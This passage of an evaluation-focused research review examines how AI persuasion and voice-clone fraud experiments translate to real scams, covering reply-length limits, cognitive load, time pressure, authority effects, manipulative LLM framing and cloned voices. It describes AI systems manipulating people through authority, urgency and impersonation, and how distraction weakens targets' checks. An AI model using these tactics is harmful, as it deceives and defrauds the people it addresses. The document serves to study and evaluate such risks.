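Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the data already collected and ℓ is the new target. If a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its target for the rest would be (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words. The final average was 55 words, close to the coached debaters' 59.

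Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6, which rules out a lead close to the original one. But a tie with the coached debaters implies that the AI still had an effect of nearly 10 points, so it kept about 70% of its persuasive power while writing less than a fifth as many words.

Part of the explanation is that the AI made more claims per word when its messages were short. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, proportionally less than its word count. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

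Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. But their figures don't fully fit this explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims but only tied with them. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the AI should have won by several points. The debaters may have had some other advantage, perhaps in choosing which points to make, or the long delays may have hurt the AI in a way that the claim count doesn't capture.

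The experiment shortened the messages and delayed them at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects. Adding two conditions would do so, one with short replies sent immediately and one with long replies sent after 92 seconds. If only length matters, the AI should keep its lead when its replies are long but delayed. If delay matters, perhaps because people lose interest while they wait, the AI should recover some of its lead when its replies are short but immediate. The study's ten-turn limit would still put short replies at a disadvantage, because ten 55-word messages contain less text than two of the AI's usual ones.

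Long, instant replies might also persuade people by leaving them no time to think of objections. Opinion changes produced this way tend to fade sooner, so the researchers checked for faster fading when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's effect had not faded faster, which is some evidence against the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people. But both remaining effects are too small for a firm comparison of how fast they faded.

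### Persuasion by voice

On a phone call, an AI has to give short replies quickly, which is one of the two combinations that the experiment left out. A 294-word message would take about two minutes to read aloud, and if the AI waited 92 seconds before answering, the clerk would assume that the call had dropped.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI can change opinions under roughly those conditions. Its 616 participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far, except for a control group, who recorded their own views. The researchers capped the model's replies at 125 tokens, perhaps 90 words, and never told it to persuade anyone. When they told it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved towards that view by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 10. When it took the opposite side, opinions moved the other way by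 0.38.

These conversations averaged 1,310 words between both speakers in just over ten minutes. In the text experiments, the unconstrained AI alone wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the constrained one about 350. A voice agent's output probably falls between the two, so the constrained result may overstate how much a phone call would limit an AI.

The study had no text condition, so it can't show whether voice is more or less persuasive than text. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used both media in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. GPT-5 talked with 32 people by text and 24 by audio, and it persuaded both groups significantly more than control conversations on unrelated topics did. The researchers capped audio clips at 30 seconds, enough for about 75 words. But they report no direct test of audio against text, and with groups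 this small, a test could have detected only a very large difference. The audio group also saw a live transcript, which people on the phone don't have.

Speaking may also change how much the target says. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) found that spoken debates contained more messages and more words than typed ones, though it examined what people argued rather than whether they changed their minds. A target who talks more leaves the caller less time to make claims but also reveals more that the caller can respond to.

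Few studies directly compare voice and text agents, and Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence as sparse. They cite a 2025 study in which Voorveld and colleagues found that a voice agent seemed more human and improved attitudes to a brand when its intonation matched the structure of its information. For political messages made by people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which video had only a small advantage over text. Neither result shows how a fluent AI voice compares with the same model in a chat window when both have the same amount of time to persuade.

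### From policy arguments to fraud

The constrained-AI result is good evidence that limits on reply length and speed can lower a model's measured capability. Testing a model only in an unrestricted chat window will probably overstate how well it would argue by text message. But attackers can often choose the channel, so testing only at human typing speed would understate what they could do with a web chat. Reply length and delay are therefore realism parameters, and evaluators should vary them separately.

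Applying the same discount to fraud would be a mistake. The experiment measured how much people's views on public policy changed, and a longer case gives people more reasons to change their views. The clerk only has to believe that the caller is the finance director and that the invoice is real. A long list of claims about the invoice would probably make him suspicious.

Participants also rated the constrained AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human. This did not obviously help its arguments about policy, but an impersonator needs to seem human. Limits on message length and reply speed could therefore leave an AI's success at fraud unchanged, or even increase it.

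## Distraction, workload and time pressure

In the experiments on AI persuasion, participants had nothing to do except read and reply. An accounts clerk targeted by a voice-cloning scam may have an invoice open on one screen, a colleague waiting for an answer and a payment run that closes in twenty minutes. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, proposed that distraction disrupts the thoughts a message would otherwise provoke. It should therefore make a weak argument, which mostly provokes objections, more convincing, and a strong argument, which mostly provokes agreement, less convincing.

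Suppose, with invented figures, that an attentive listener has five thoughts against a weak argument and one in favour, a balance of four against. If a second task halves the number of each, the balance shrinks to two against, and she ends up less opposed. For a strong argument with five thoughts in favour and one against, the same distraction shrinks the balance from four in favour to two.

Petty and colleagues tested this by playing students a strong or weak version of a message about tuition fees while the students noted where an X flashed on a screen. The X appeared up to 20 times a minute. As the flashes became more frequent, students agreed more with the weak version and less with the strong one.

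If the theory holds for the clerk, distraction should help a caller who wants money sent to a new account, because a distracted clerk is less likely to think of the obvious objections. But it should hinder a chatbot that relies on a long series of good reasons. An evaluator who added the same second task to a fraud test and a persuasion test could therefore see the fraud score rise and the persuasion score fall.

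The theory is about arguments, but a deception often fails because of a small warning sign, such as a mispronounced name or an odd web address. The target has to notice the sign and weigh it against everything that makes the message look genuine. Researchers use the term "cognitive load", the demand that other tasks make on working memory and attention, for several conditions that could interfere with these steps in different ways.

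A second task draws attention away from the message as it arrives. If the clerk is reading figures to a colleague, he may miss the mispronounced name, or hear it and forget it before the caller mentions the payment.

A person with too much work has to choose what to neglect. He can give each call less attention or ignore some calls altogether, including the fraudulent one.

A time limit makes people decide before they have finished thinking. They may notice that something is odd and still approve a payment because they have no time to work out what it is.

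### Remembering numbers while judging emails

The largest experiments on the effect of a second task used phishing emails, fraudulent messages that try to get people to click a link, open a file or give away a password. *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two online experiments in which people judged emails while remembering information for another task. There were 977 participants, according to Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don't mix, new study shows*. The heavy memory load was eight digits and the light load two, according to *Beware Phishing Scams* (2025), in the newsletter of the trade association LeadingAge Ohio.

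Lu and colleagues based their predictions on a theory that a goal guides behaviour only while it is active in memory, and that it fades when another task takes over. Someone who is busy remembering eight digits may know how to spot a phishing email but not think to check for one. If so, a reminder to check should help even though it teaches them nothing new.

As predicted, people with more to remember were less accurate, and a short reminder before the emails raised accuracy and reduced the harm from the memory task. The fact that the reminder helped is good evidence that load can keep people from checking at all, as well as make them check badly.

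The effect of load seems to have been small. *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (Ahmad, 2025), a news summary edited with AI tools, gives coefficients from the statistical models. In the first experiment, high memory load had a coefficient of −0.124 for accuracy (p = 0.049) and −0.066 for the quality of decisions (p = 0.008). In the second experiment, the reminder had a coefficient of 0.230 (p < 0.001). Each p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

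These figures are hard to convert to percentages. The smaller of the two load coefficients has the much lower p-value, which would be strange if both were on the same standardised scale and came from the same people. If the accuracy coefficient is standardised, load explains about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy and lowers it by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A p-value of 0.049 is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Binghamton University and Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, both wrote that accuracy "plummeted", which is far too strong for an effect of this size.

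The universities' accounts also conflict over which emails people found hardest to detect. The experiments compared emails that promised a gain, such as a gift card, with those that threatened a loss, such as a locked account. Parker reports that threats drew scrutiny without any prompting. Lawson (2025), in *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*, an interview with the co-author Milena Head, also reports that threats were easier to recognise. Binghamton University's article first gives the same account, but then quotes another co-author, Jinglu Jiang, calling threatening messages "hardest to detect, no matter what you do".

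The abstract by Lu and colleagues reports that reminders mattered more for emails that promised gains than for emails that threatened losses. It doesn't settle why. Threats may have already made people suspicious, so that a reminder added little, or they may have deceived people with or without a reminder. Acceptance rates for both kinds of email, with and without the reminder, would show which explanation is right. Acceptance rates for genuine account warnings are also needed, so that general distrust isn't mistaken for better detection.

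### A second task while listening

Gohsen and colleagues studied a situation closer to the clerk's phone call. Their 30 participants heard clips of four well-known newsreaders and clones of their voices, each 11 to 15 seconds long. Before the test, everyone listened to a genuine sample of each newsreader. They then judged 24 clips with no other task and 24 while doing a digit task. In the digit task, they watched digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Half the participants started with the digit task and the other half started without it.

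Average accuracy was 68% without the second task and 66% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.6). During the second task, accuracy varied more between people on the clones (the standard deviation rose from 17 to 24 percentage points) and less on genuine clips. A second task might help some listeners and harm others without changing the average, but each person heard only about a dozen clones per condition, and among 30 people a change in spread of that size is close to what chance alone could produce.

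The participants then watched eight news videos in which the newsreader never appeared, four of them with a cloned voice-over. Accuracy rose to 75%, significantly higher than in either of the earlier conditions. On average, people accepted 78% of genuine voices and 29% of clones. These average rates give a d′ of about 1.3, compared with about 0.86 from the corresponding rates of 70% and 37% in the audio conditions. The criterion was nearly the same in both, so accuracy improved because people were better at distinguishing clones from genuine voices.

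Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help people concentrate, as background music does in some studies. A simpler explanation is practice, because the videos always came last. Accuracy had already risen from 65% in whichever audio condition came first to 68% in the one that came second. That rise was not significant, but another of the same size would account for nearly half of the gain with video. The videos also used different recordings, which may have been easier. To find out whether video helps, someone would have to play the same recordings with and without pictures, in random order.

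People may also make up for a distraction by taking longer. In *Gone Phishing*, Slifkin (2024) ran three experiments in which people sorted emails into phishing and legitimate ones and were sometimes interrupted by another task. The interruptions varied in length in one experiment, in difficulty in another and in similarity to the email task in the third. None of this changed accuracy, although accuracy was low throughout. Interrupted participants took longer, and eye-tracking showed them rereading parts of the email.

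The clerk can reread an email in the same way, but he can't replay a phone call. If he misses the caller's odd pronunciation because a colleague is speaking, he can't hear it again unless he asks the caller to repeat it. Slifkin's result therefore gives little reassurance about live speech, or about email when the reader has no time to reread.

### Twice as many emails in the same time

Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, tested overwork more directly. They asked 26 people, mostly students, to stand in for a sick colleague who was organising an event by reading the colleague's emails and filling in a planning spreadsheet. Each person did two 15-minute sessions, one with 15 emails and one with 30. Each session included two phishing emails, one that looked relevant to the event and one that did not. The instructions mentioned reporting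 suspicious emails, but nobody told participants that the study was about phishing.

The heavier session did overload people. They rated its demands at 39 out of 60, compared with 31 for the lighter one, and wrist sensors recorded more peaks of arousal. Fourteen people finished the lighter session at least a minute early, while three finished the heavier one early. Average reading time fell from 21.3 to 11.4 seconds per email.

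Zhuo and colleagues expected hurried readers to click on more phishing emails. They clicked on fewer, though the difference was not statistically significant.

| People who clicked, out of 26 | 15 emails | 30 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email relevant to the task | 11 | 8 |
| Less relevant phishing email | 5 | 0 |
| At least one of the two | 12 | 8 |

The reading times help to explain this. Nearly all the time people saved came from legitimate emails. They cut their reading of relevant ones from 43 to 22 seconds and of irrelevant ones from 11 to 5. They spent only 6 seconds on phishing emails in the lighter session and 5 in the heavier one, and looked at the sender's details for about a second in both. People weren't checking phishing emails carefully even in the lighter session, so a heavier workload could hardly make them check less. In interviews afterwards, none of them mentioned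 checking the actual address behind a link.

Overwork also protected some people, because they could skip the phishing emails. More than half of the participants said they had ignored at least three of the four phishing emails as irrelevant. One participant finished the lighter session early, went back to the emails he had passed over and clicked on phishing links. Two others said they would have gone back if they had had time. A 15-minute test counts these people as safe, but at work they might open the same email later.

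Zhuo and colleagues considered relevance as an explanation. In the heavier session, the relevant phishing email drew eight more clicks than the other one, which was a significant difference. In the lighter session it drew six more, which was not. They conclude that relevance matters when workload is high, but the two gaps are almost the same size, so the counts don't support this. The data support the simpler conclusion that people clicked more on phishing emails that seemed to belong to their work, however busy they were.

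### Why the results differ

Lu and colleagues found that load made people easier to deceive, while the other experiments found no clear effect. Small samples explain part of the disagreement. The averages and spreads that Gohsen and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of load from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about four. If Lu and colleagues' coefficient is standardised, it implies a loss of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, or about three points on this scale. Gohsen and colleagues observed a loss of two. The two studies may therefore have found a similar effect, but an experiment of this kind would need nearly 200 listeners to have a good chance of detecting it.

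The workload experiment is even less precise. The difference in the share of people who clicked could be anything from a fall of about 41 percentage points to a rise of about 10. *SoK*, an earlier review of 45 papers by Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022), classed email studies with fewer than 55 people per group as small. The same team's workload experiment had well below that number, though having each person work under both conditions partly makes up for the small sample.

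The second task in the voice experiment may also have been too easy. Only 11 of the 30 participants found judging voices easier without it. Thirteen found no difference, and six thought the extra task made judging easier. Gohsen and colleagues answer that people who did better on the digits did slightly worse on the voices, as they would if both tasks drew on the same limited capacity. But this correlation was weak (−0.19) and not significantly different from zero, so the task may well have demanded very little of people. Zhuo and colleagues' result needs another explanation, because their heavier session was plainly demanding.

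A second task may do more harm when it uses the same mental resources as the first. Watching for a 3 after a 1 requires sight and a little memory, while judging a voice requires hearing. Remembering eight digits probably interferes more with reading an email, because people tend to rehearse digits silently in words. If so, the clerk would miss more flaws in a cloned voice while talking with a colleague than while watching a spreadsheet update. None of these experiments gave people a second task that involved listening or speaking. Slifkin found that interruptions similar to the main task did no more harm than other interruptions, which counts slightly against the idea. However, her participants dealt with the interruption and the email one after the other.

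The timing of the judgement also matters. In the voice experiment, people gave their verdict after both the clip and the digit task had ended. The second task could stop them from noticing a flaw, but it could not distract them while they weighed what they had noticed. The clerk, by contrast, has to listen, type and decide during the same call.

The main reason for the workload result is probably that Zhuo and colleagues' participants could ignore a phishing email and lose nothing. Lu and colleagues' participants had to give a verdict on every email, as Gohsen and colleagues' listeners did on every clip. *The impact of attention and task performance on antiphishing performance* describes the conflict that employees face between guarding against phishing and staying productive. When ignoring a message is both safe and quick, it serves both goals, and a busy person is harder to deceive. The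 goals conflict when ignoring a message could have bad consequences. For example, the clerk can let a strange email wait, but he can't easily ignore a call that seems to come from the finance director.

Field evidence is mixed as well. Zhuo and colleagues cite a simulated phishing campaign in healthcare in which workload was significantly related to clicking. They also cite a simulation in which people under high load were less susceptible, because the load came from checking whether messages were legitimate.

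### Deadlines and enforced pauses

Psychologists disagree about whether thinking more helps people reject false news. On the older view, people believe false news because they haven't thought enough, so a time limit should do harm. Others argue that people use reasoning mainly to defend what suits their politics, so extra thought helps them justify false news that favours their side. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested these views by having people judge each headline twice. For the first answer, participants had only a few seconds and had to remember a visual pattern. They could then reconsider with no time limit and nothing to remember. A comparison group answered once, without either constraint.

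Bago and colleagues report that people believed false headlines more in their hurried answers than in their considered ones, but did not believe true headlines more. This pattern lowers d′ and moves the criterion towards acceptance by half the amount that d′ falls, whereas restaurant noise mostly moved the criterion. Political division was the same in the hurried and considered answers, which counts against the view that people think in order to defend their side.

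This is fairly good evidence that thinking helps people reject falsehoods, but it can't show how much of the harm came from the deadline, because people gave the same answers while also remembering a pattern. An evaluator who wants to measure the effects of time pressure and memory load separately would need one group with only the deadline and another with only the pattern to remember.

In *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues varied time pressure by itself. In two experiments, people sorted phishing and genuine emails under high or low time pressure. The researchers measured sensitivity and readiness to accept separately, so their design can show which of the two a deadline changes. In *Persuasion under pressure*, Auton and Sturman (2025) studied time constraints together with the persuasion principles that a phishing email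 uses. Evaluators need to distinguish the reader's actual time pressure from any urgency the email claims, because either can occur without the other.

In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues tested whether giving people extra time helps them avoid phishing links. They asked 1,320 people to go through 15 emails, count the links and check that they worked. Three emails contained a phishing link. Most participants saw a warning when they moved the mouse over it, and some of them also could not click the link for two, three, four or five seconds. Those with a delay clicked on 42.2% of the phishing links, compared with 50.5% for those who saw a warning without a delay. The length of the delay made no clear difference in the main analysis.

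Some warnings in both groups made people click on the full web address inside the warning instead of the original link, which lowered clicking even without a delay. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, we can roughly estimate the delay's effect with each type of warning from the published averages. The delay cut clicks from nearly 60% to about 47% with an ordinary warning, and from about 42% to about 38% when people had to click on the address in the warning. A delay seems to add less when something else already makes people look at the address.

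The pause may have made people more cautious without making them better at telling phishing links from genuine ones. Each participant also saw the warning on one genuine link. Those with a delay clicked on 41.4% of these, and on 42.2% of phishing links. If they had used the few extra seconds to work out which links were dangerous, the gap should have been wider. The comparison is imperfect, because the genuine link always came after all three phishing links, and people clicked less as they saw more warnings.

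The delay also came with a warning in every case, so the experiment can't show what a pause would do for someone with no reason to be suspicious. The click rates don't carry over to real inboxes, where Petelka and colleagues expect them to be lower. People who saw no warning clicked on 87.5% of the phishing links, and most participants (59%) said they had clicked because they felt safe in a research study.

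### How the tests compare with a working day

The word "load" covers very different amounts of work in these experiments.

| Experiment | Load or time allowed | Closest match in the clerk's day |
|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | An X to locate, up to 20 times a minute | Watching for chat messages during a call |
| Lu and colleagues | Eight digits to remember, compared with two | Remembering an invoice number while reading an email |
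| Gohsen and colleagues | A new digit every 0.8 seconds for up to 15 seconds, with one sequence to catch | Half-watching a screen during a short voicemail |
| Slifkin | Repeated interruptions, with time to reread afterwards | A colleague's question in the middle of an email |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 30 emails in 15 minutes, compared with 15 | Clearing a backlog before a meeting |
| Bago and colleagues | A few seconds per headline, plus a pattern to remember | Glancing at the news while doing something else |
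| Petelka and colleagues | Two to five extra seconds before a link works | A forced pause before confirming a payment |

Only the workload experiment resembles a busy spell at work, and an intense one. Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index reported that the average worker receives 117 emails a day. Emails in the heavier session arrived fast enough to reach that number in an hour. Even the lighter session, at one email a minute, was faster than most people's average day, so the experiment compared busy people with very busy people. Someone with nothing pressing to do might behave differently from both.

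The second tasks were milder than what the clerk faces. Eight digits is about as much as most people can hold in memory, but the digits are meaningless and nobody loses money by forgetting them. A difficult spreadsheet or an impatient colleague makes demands that change from moment to moment, and the clerk cares about the outcome. The digit task in the voice experiment occupied people for about five minutes in total, and for no longer than one clip at a time. None of these experiments was designed to test people at the end of a long shift, when tiredness might weaken their checking even if each call were easy to handle.

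Bago and colleagues, however, set a much stricter time limit than the clerk faces. They allowed a few seconds, while he has twenty minutes, which would be enough to ring the finance director back. Whether he feels able to take that time depends partly on what he has to finish before the payment run closes and partly on what the caller says.

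## Authority, urgency and a familiar voice

The accounts clerk has twenty minutes before the payment run closes, and he may not ring the finance director back even though it would take perhaps two. Checking up on a superior can seem insolent, especially one who says he is in a hurry, and it seems pointless if the clerk recognises the voice. The director's rank, his hurry and his familiar voice all give the clerk a reason to pay that doesn't depend on whether the invoice is genuine. How often people act on such reasons varies widely. Nearly every nurse complied in one hospital experiment on telephone orders, but about one in nine did in another.

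### When the source matters more than the argument

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested when people go by who is speaking and when they go by what is said. They played 145 students a recorded case for requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Some heard strong arguments, backed by statistics. Others heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the message's author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

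The researchers told half the students that the recording came from a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, and the other half that it came from a report by a class at a local high school. The same man read every version. The researchers also varied what the students had at stake by telling some that the university might introduce changes the following year, and others that it might do so only in ten years, after they had left.

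The table gives average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher means more favourable. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Arguments | Next year, commission | Next year, school class | In ten years, commission | In ten years, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect the students themselves, the quality of the arguments shifted their attitudes by about 1.1 on average and the source by only 0.1. When it couldn't affect them, the arguments shifted attitudes by 0.3 and the source by 0.7. The source made its largest difference, 0.89, when the arguments were weak and the exam couldn't affect the students.

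The evidence that the source matters more when people have less at stake is weaker than these averages suggest, because that interaction only just reached statistical significance. Students who heard weak arguments from the commission also didn't agree significantly more than students who heard nothing. So part of the gap may come from students dismissing the school class rather than deferring to the professor.

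Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern with likable and unlikable speakers. People with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one, while people with more at stake were slightly more persuaded by the unlikable speaker's five. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself work as a cue, since a listener can notice that a speaker has a lot to say without thinking about the arguments. The same doubt applies to the finding that chatbots persuade more when they make more claims, because some of their targets may have noticed only how many claims there were.

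Petty and colleagues expected people to rely on the source when they cared less or were less able to think about the message, for example because they were distracted. A company payment matters to the clerk, so on this theory he should look hard at the request, but he may still rely on the source if he is too busy to think about it.

The clerk's position also differs from the students' in a way the theory doesn't cover. A careful student can ignore who is arguing for an exam, because the source doesn't change how good the argument is. But the finance director's rank is a good reason to obey an instruction to pay, so careful thought about the invoice won't protect the clerk unless he also asks whether the caller is the finance director.

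### Orders by telephone

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested whether nurses would obey an unverified caller. A man claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses at work, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg, and said he was in a great hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, hospital rules forbade orders by telephone and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. The nurses didn't know they were in an experiment. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received one.

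Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug. In interviews afterwards, about half of them said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Clearer print on the label might have helped the nurses who hadn't noticed, but not those who had and trusted the doctor. Only one nurse asked who the caller was and why he was on the ward.

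The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused. The experiment may therefore reveal more about a rule that everyone was used to breaking than about obedience to an outrageous order. If the finance director often orders payments by phone, the clerk won't treat a phone call as a warning sign either.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 12 graduate nurses and 21 students at another hospital and asked what they would do. All the students and 10 of the graduates said they would refuse. Including the students inflates the contrast, but even among the graduates 83% said they would refuse, compared with the 5% of telephoned nurses who did. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups were different people and those answering the questionnaire had no impatient doctor on the line. According to the science-video publisher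 JoVE, several of Hofling's investigators had also expected little compliance.

People still underestimate obedience to authority. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study in which Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults about Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. The adults predicted far less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from others. Half of them had learned that 65% of Milgram's participants went to the maximum voltage, but this made no significant difference to their predictions for themselves. An evaluator who asks participants whether they *would* pay the invoice should therefore expect them to underestimate how likely they are to pay it.

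### When nurses knew the drug and could ask a colleague

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with changes that brought it closer to ordinary hospital practice. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared the overdose.

Small samples can't explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for compliance runs from about 77% to almost 100% in Hofling's experiment, and from about 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's.

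Rank and Jacobson changed three details at once, so the two experiments don't show that one realistic detail can reverse a result. If each detail can be present or absent, there are eight combinations, and the experiments cover only two of them, all three present and all three absent. Simply Psychology found no modern field experiment with telephone orders that covers the other six. The two experiments also used nurses from different hospitals and were published eleven years apart.

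JoVE credits the fall in compliance to the nurses' chance to talk with others. But having colleagues to consult isn't always enough. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, which Simply Psychology also describes, 48 teams treated a child in a mock resuscitation while a senior doctor working with the researchers gave an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it. They did so more often when the doctor behaved more hierarchically and when team members did little to challenge one another.

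Milgram's experiments suggest that the clerk needs a colleague who will object, and that one who just sits at the next desk may not help. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. Eight factors influenced obedience, including how legitimate and how directive the experimenter was, how far away he was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. Many of Milgram's conditions were small, but he varied the situation far more than Hofling did.

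Familiarity with the drug is another plausible cause. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does to a patient can judge the order for herself. Hofling's drug was invented, so no nurse could have known anything about it. The equivalent for the clerk is knowing the supplier, its usual bank and the normal size of its invoices.

The effect of using a known doctor's name is harder to interpret. A known name should make an order more credible, so it may have raised compliance while the other two changes lowered it. But a nurse who knew the doctor might also have noticed that the caller didn't sound like him, since an impostor in 1977 couldn't copy his voice. If the wrong voice gave some of the callers away, voice cloning would now remove that protection, and compliance in the same situation could be higher than 11%.

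Pressure doesn't always make people more deferential. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato and colleagues tested whether a high cognitive load would make students more obedient. Fifty-nine trainee paramedics and respiratory therapists watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to put a breathing tube into a mannequin, and 38 challenged him directly. Simply Psychology reports that, contrary to expectation, students under higher load challenged him more often. Speaking up about someone else's mistake differs from refusing an order, but the result counts against assuming that a busy clerk is necessarily more obedient.

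Compliance was 95% when nurses had to act alone on an unfamiliar drug, and 11% when they knew the drug and had colleagues beside them. Both situations are realistic, so adding "a caller with authority" to a test doesn't fully specify the condition. The result may depend more on what the target knows about the request and whom he can ask than on the caller's rank.

### Authority and consensus in a chatbot's advice

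A language model can also invoke authority in text. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks each, in which an AI's suggestion came with or without a manipulative framing. Authority framing presented the suggestion as guidance from experts or officials, and social proof implied that most people agreed with it. The participants didn't know that the study was about manipulation.

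The researchers measured susceptibility with an index from 0 to 1 that combines whether people complied, how their trust in AI changed and how emotionally they reacted.

| Framing | Mild wording | Strong wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Social proof | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Appeal to the common good | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
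| None | – | – | 0.22 |

Authority scored highest, but the strength of the wording mattered more than the type of framing. Changing the wording from mild to strong raised the authority score by about 0.33, while authority's average lead over social proof was 0.09. Asif and colleagues don't report a direct test of that lead. The urgency condition mixed scarcity, fear and deadlines, so it can't isolate the effect of haste.

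The practical effect is also hard to judge from the index. A score of 0.58 doesn't mean that 58% of people complied. The researchers recorded whether each person accepted the AI's suggestion but didn't report acceptance rates separately, so the higher scores could come largely from changes in trust or mood.

Some of the statistics don't fit together either. The paper gives an effect size (partial η², roughly the share of variation that the framing explains) of 0.41. It can also be calculated from the reported test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41:

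partial η² = (4 × 28.41) / (4 × 28.41 + 476) ≈ 0.19

An effect of 0.19 would still be substantial. The paper also reports the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The finding that manipulative framing raised the index is more believable than the exact size of the increase or the ranking of the four types.

This was also a weaker kind of authority than the finance director's, because participants could ignore an expert's advice without having to answer to anyone. The clerk may have to explain a refusal to his boss.

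### Urgent voices in scam calls

In their scam-call experiment of February 2026, Bhatti and colleagues recorded every script in a calm and an urgent version. The AI voices were stock voices from a commercial service and did not imitate any particular person. The 22 listeners classified each of the 16 clips as human or AI, or said they were unsure.

More listeners called each of the four urgent AI clips human than AI, but this was true of only two of the four calm clips. Listeners called one of the two AI voices human more often when it sounded urgent and the other less often, so these counts are weak evidence that urgency makes a synthetic voice more convincing.

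| AI voice and type of call | Judged human when urgent (of 22) | Judged human when calm (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| First voice, bank | 13 | 16 |
| First voice, prize | 10 | 12 |
| Second voice, tax | 13 | 9 at most |
| Second voice, lottery | 12 | 8 at most |

(For two of the calm clips, the paper gives only the share who answered "AI", which sets an upper limit on how many answered "human".)

An urgent delivery seems to have helped one voice pass as human and slightly hurt the other. The differences amount to a few listeners per clip, so they may be due to chance. They may also reflect how well each voice performed urgency, since listeners tended to hear emotional expression as human and a flat delivery as artificial. Listeners judged real people the same way and were often wrong. They did worst on an urgent recording of a human caller in the bank script, which 15 of 22 listeners called AI.

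The study's overall accuracy of 37.5% is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. People who said "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time would average 37.5%. The figure is therefore compatible with the d′ near zero that Bhatti and colleagues report, and doesn't imply that listeners systematically confused human voices with AI ones. The nine listeners who had taken part in a security awareness programme did little better than the whole group, misclassifying 9.6 clips on average compared with 10.

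Nobody asked these listeners to do anything, so the experiment can't show whether urgency makes people comply. Sounding human is also different from sounding legitimate. Some participants classified clips as AI because they assumed that banks use automated voices. A customer with the same assumption might recognise a synthetic voice and still believe that the bank was calling.

### A voice the target recognises

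An impersonator needs the clerk to accept that the voice belongs to the finance director. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, measured whether people accept a voice as a particular person's separately from whether they think it sounds real. They used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each.

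In one experiment, 304 participants, who weren't told that some voices might be synthetic, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the median participant answered "same" every time. When one of the two was a clone, the median participant answered "same" 83% of the time. The median was only 11% for genuine recordings of two different people whose voices software had matched as similar, so participants weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

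Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They judged 67% of the genuine clips and 39% of the clones to be real, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and almost no bias toward either answer.

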